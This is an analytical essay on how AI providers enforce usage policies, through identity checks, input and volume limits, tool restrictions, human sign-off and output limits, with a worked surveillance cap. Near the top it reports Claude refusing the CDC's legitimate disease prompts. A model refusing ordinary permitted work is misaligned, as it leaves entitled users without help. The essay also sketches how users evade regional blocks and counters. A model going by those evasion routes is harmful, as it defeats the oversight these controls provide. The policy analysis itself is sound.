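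### The disease agency that Claude refused

In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. The order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California doesn't describe the prompts, but the CDC tracks dangerous diseases and presumably has to ask about them.

Anthropic worked with the government and its partner companies to make the model suit "the CDC's mission and expertise". An email from the later contract talks with the Pentagon described the problem as "now almost resolved". The court found no sign that the CDC considered the limits malicious or negligent, or that it was unhappy with the solution. Government lawyers still cited the refusals repeatedly in their case against the company, so a wrongful refusal can annoy a customer and also be used against the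 provider in court.

A customer's identity is a good proxy for intended use here. Anyone can confirm that a customer is the CDC, its legal mission gives it a reason to ask about pathogens, and very few of its staff are likely to want a weapon. A provider that knows who the customer is can safely answer questions it would otherwise refuse.

### A verified user with two purposes

An intelligence agency is just as easy to identify, but identifying it does much less to establish whether a use is permitted. The same analysts, with the same clearances, could work on a lawful investigation and a forbidden surveillance programme on the same day. In the Pentagon dispute, for example, Anthropic never doubted who its customer was.

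The same problem arises with security testing. A tester at an approved firm can run a script against a client's network and later against a former employer's. Anthropic asks in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Their confirmation is a promise about how the team works, and it doesn't tie a particular session to a particular network.

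Identity checks still reduce the number of offenders. Suppose 10,000 people want a model to write attack code and 100 of them mean harm. If verification turns away 90 of the 100, along with 20% of the honest applicants, 10 offenders remain among 7,930 approved users. The share of offenders falls from 1% to about 0.13%, but 1,980 honest people lose access. The provider can't find the remaining 10 offenders by repeating the identity checks, and they now have a more permissive model than before.

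In the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page, Anthropic was more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they were more likely to pass on the model's abilities or put them to another use. A later version omits this passage. Using an applicant's main customers as a proxy for that risk would have excluded some firms that only defend army networks, and admitted a firm with mostly commercial clients and one spy agency.

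A provider can also check a user's location without knowing their purpose. McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes five cases in which users got around Anthropic's regional blocks and disguised their research. Regional blocks also shut out honest vaccine researchers in the countries they cover, and they don't stop dangerous researchers elsewhere, such as in Boston.

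### What data goes in

Some rules limit what the customer may give the model. By default, members of Anthropic's cyber programme may work only on their own organisation's code, products and infrastructure, or report flaws they find independently. A provider could check part of this by asking the customer to put a file containing a secret code on the website to be tested, which only someone who controls the site can do. This would stop many attacks on strangers' sites. But it would also block testers who have the owner's permission but don't control the site, and it would miss attackers who look for flaws in their own copy of widely used software, because other people's copies have the same flaws.

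For surveillance, a provider could accept personal records only with a digital signature from their source. A telephone company could sign the records it hands over under a court order, while records from a data broker would have no signature. The rule would block records bought in bulk, but also lawful records from a foreign police force that doesn't sign its files. It would not stop an agency that collects records lawfully for one case from reusing them in a forbidden programme.

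Irregular suggests considering the age of a software flaw. A model might refuse to write attack code for a flaw published this week, when few people have installed the patch, but write it for an old one. This rule would hurt defenders who urgently want to test their own systems against new flaws, and it would still help attackers whose victims never install patches.

### How much the customer asks for

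A limit on volume works when the harm grows with scale, as in distillation and mass surveillance, but not against a single break-in. A customer who obeys the limit has to shrink the forbidden project, perhaps until it is no longer worth doing.

Anthropic's caps of 75 and 25 users limit the number of people instead of requests. If an organisation goes over its cap, every workspace loses its special access until the number of users falls back within the cap. The caps reduce the number of insiders who could misuse the model, but one insider can still use it as much as the organisation's usage limits allow.

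### What equipment the model controls

An AI agent acts through the tools connected to it, so an inspector can check those connections once instead of judging every request. If a security agent can reach only the addresses listed in a signed test agreement, it can't itself break into anyone else's network. The restriction blocks some lawful work, because testers often discover servers the client forgot to list. It also fails if the tester copies the agent's script and runs it from another computer. Anthropic requires outbound network controls for its two higher levels, but its page doesn't require those controls to limit access to agreed targets.

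For weapons, the rule could forbid any connection that lets a model's output reach the firing controls without a person in between. Unlike OpenAI's ban on running its models on devices in the field, this rule would also cover a model in a data centre. A customer that complied would lose the ability to fire at machine speed. But the rule would also prohibit a defensive gun that has to shoot down an incoming missile within seconds, and it would permit an officer to copy coordinates from one screen to another without looking at the photograph.

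### Whether a named person approved the result

Requiring a named person to approve each result is meant to close that gap. Anthropic already uses a version of this rule. A security firm that serves clients through the cyber programme may give them only finished work that its staff have reviewed, and a named company officer must sign off on the service.

A digital signature can prove that someone with the right credentials pressed a button, and when. It gives investigators a person to question, and people tend to be more careful when their name is on a decision. But it doesn't prove that the person looked at the evidence, since an officer who approves 40 targets in two minutes still produces 40 valid signatures.

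A stricter rule could require at least ten minutes per target and limit each officer to 30 targets a day, both of which can be checked in a log. The limits would delay urgent lawful attacks, and an officer could still let the ten minutes pass without reviewing the target. A better check would be to insert known mistakes among the targets, as airport security services do when they project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. If an officer approves 8 of 20 planted targets that are obviously school buses, the approvals aren't an effective check, even if every one is signed. The test measures attention over time, though, and can't establish that any particular approval was careful.

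### Limiting the output and ignoring the purpose

A provider can also limit what the model tells anyone, rather than try to work out who is asking. OpenAI trained GPT-5 this way before releasing it in August 2025. It had trained earlier models to comply or refuse depending on whether the user seemed to mean harm. The company's paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the newer training, which rewards the most helpful answer within the safety policy and penalises more serious breaches more heavily. When a user asks how much energy will ignite a particular firework mixture, for example, the model can leave out the calculation but give general safety advice and point to the manufacturer's instructions.

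OpenAI compared GPT-5, which was trained with safe completions, to o3, an older model trained to refuse, and also compared the two training methods in a controlled experiment. It reported that safe completions made answers safer, especially on dual-use questions, and the model considerably more helpful, and that the remaining failures were less severe. OpenAI ran these tests itself and judged the answers against its own policy, but the result is plausible because the method does not depend on guessing the user's intentions.

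Limiting the detail in answers works when a forbidden use needs more detail than most permitted ones. A general explanation of how antibodies recognise a virus is enough for a student but does little for an attacker, who needs to know which exact changes to make to the virus. It also fails vaccine researchers, and perhaps the CDC, who need the same detail as the attacker.

Providers have since combined limits on output with identity checks. OpenAI runs an access programme for life scientists that lets its models give vetted users more detail on dual-use topics, while still blocking anything associated with weapons. Anthropic also limits output, but without judging the user, since everyone who asks Fable 5 about virology gets an answer from the weaker Opus 5.

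Limiting the output can separate two uses only if some answer is good enough for the permitted use but not for the forbidden one. No such answer exists for the table of contacts. The lawful investigation and the forbidden programme both need names, numbers and dates, so leaving out half the contacts would spoil the table equally for both. A vaguer phishing email would also be worse for an honest company.

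### A cap on the number of residents searched

Limits on volume are more promising for the surveillance rule. Suppose the provider replaces "no mass surveillance" with a rule that the agency may use the model to compile contacts for at most 50 different residents in each authorised case. A court or an inspector general registers each case and gives it a number. Every request must include a case number, and a counter blocks requests for a fifty-first resident in the same case. The provider needs to see only the totals, and attestation could show that an agency on an air-gapped network is running the agreed counter.

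Suppose also that the agency has 200 authorised cases a year, and that the forbidden programme is meant to cover 3 million residents. The cap allows 200 × 50 = 10,000 residents a year. To cover 3 million, the agency would have to register 60,000 cases, 300 times as many as it has, which the court would notice.

The right number depends on how many residents lawful cases involve. The table's last column uses invented but reasonable figures, with most cases small and a few very large.

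| Cap per case | Most residents the agency can search in a year | Share of the 3 million | Lawful cases that need more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.07% | 90 of 200 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.3% | 20 of 200 |
| 200 | 40,000 | 1.3% | 4 of 200 |
| 1,000 | 200,000 | 6.7% | 1 of 200 |

A cap of 50 would stop any attempt to search the whole population one person at a time. The FBI searched for more than 19,000 campaign donors under a single justification, and the cap would have stopped that search after 50 donors.

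Small abuses would still be possible. An official could search for 40 journalists under one case number, or for a former girlfriend under another. If lawful work uses about 3,000 of the 10,000 places, the agency has 7,000 left, enough to cover the organisers of a large protest movement. The agency could also replace names with labels to evade the counter, or do the forbidden part with an open-weights model.

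The rule also has to define whom it counts. If it counts everyone in a table, a single suspect with 100 contacts would break a cap of 50, and almost all lawful work would stop. Counting only the people the agency searches for is more workable, but then 10,000 tables that each list 100 contacts could expose up to a million people the rule doesn't count.

The 20 lawful cases over the cap might include a fraud with 1,500 victims, or a bombing in which investigators need to check every phone that was near the scene. The court could raise the cap for such a case, and in an emergency the agency could search first and justify the search within three days. The court, not the provider, should decide these exceptions, and 20 a year is a manageable number to review. If the court approved every request, the cap would restrict little, so the court should publish how many exceptions it grants and how many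 residents they cover.

A customer that insists on "any lawful use" would reject the cap, since it blocks some lawful work by design. Other customers could at least bargain with the provider over whether the number should be 50 or 200, which is easier than agreeing on what "mass" means.

Auditing a sample of case files, as with the police searches, would catch some of the abuses that the cap misses. If 40 of the 3,000 residents searched in a year had nothing to do with the cases they were searched under, a random sample of 200 would include at least one of them about 94% of the time.
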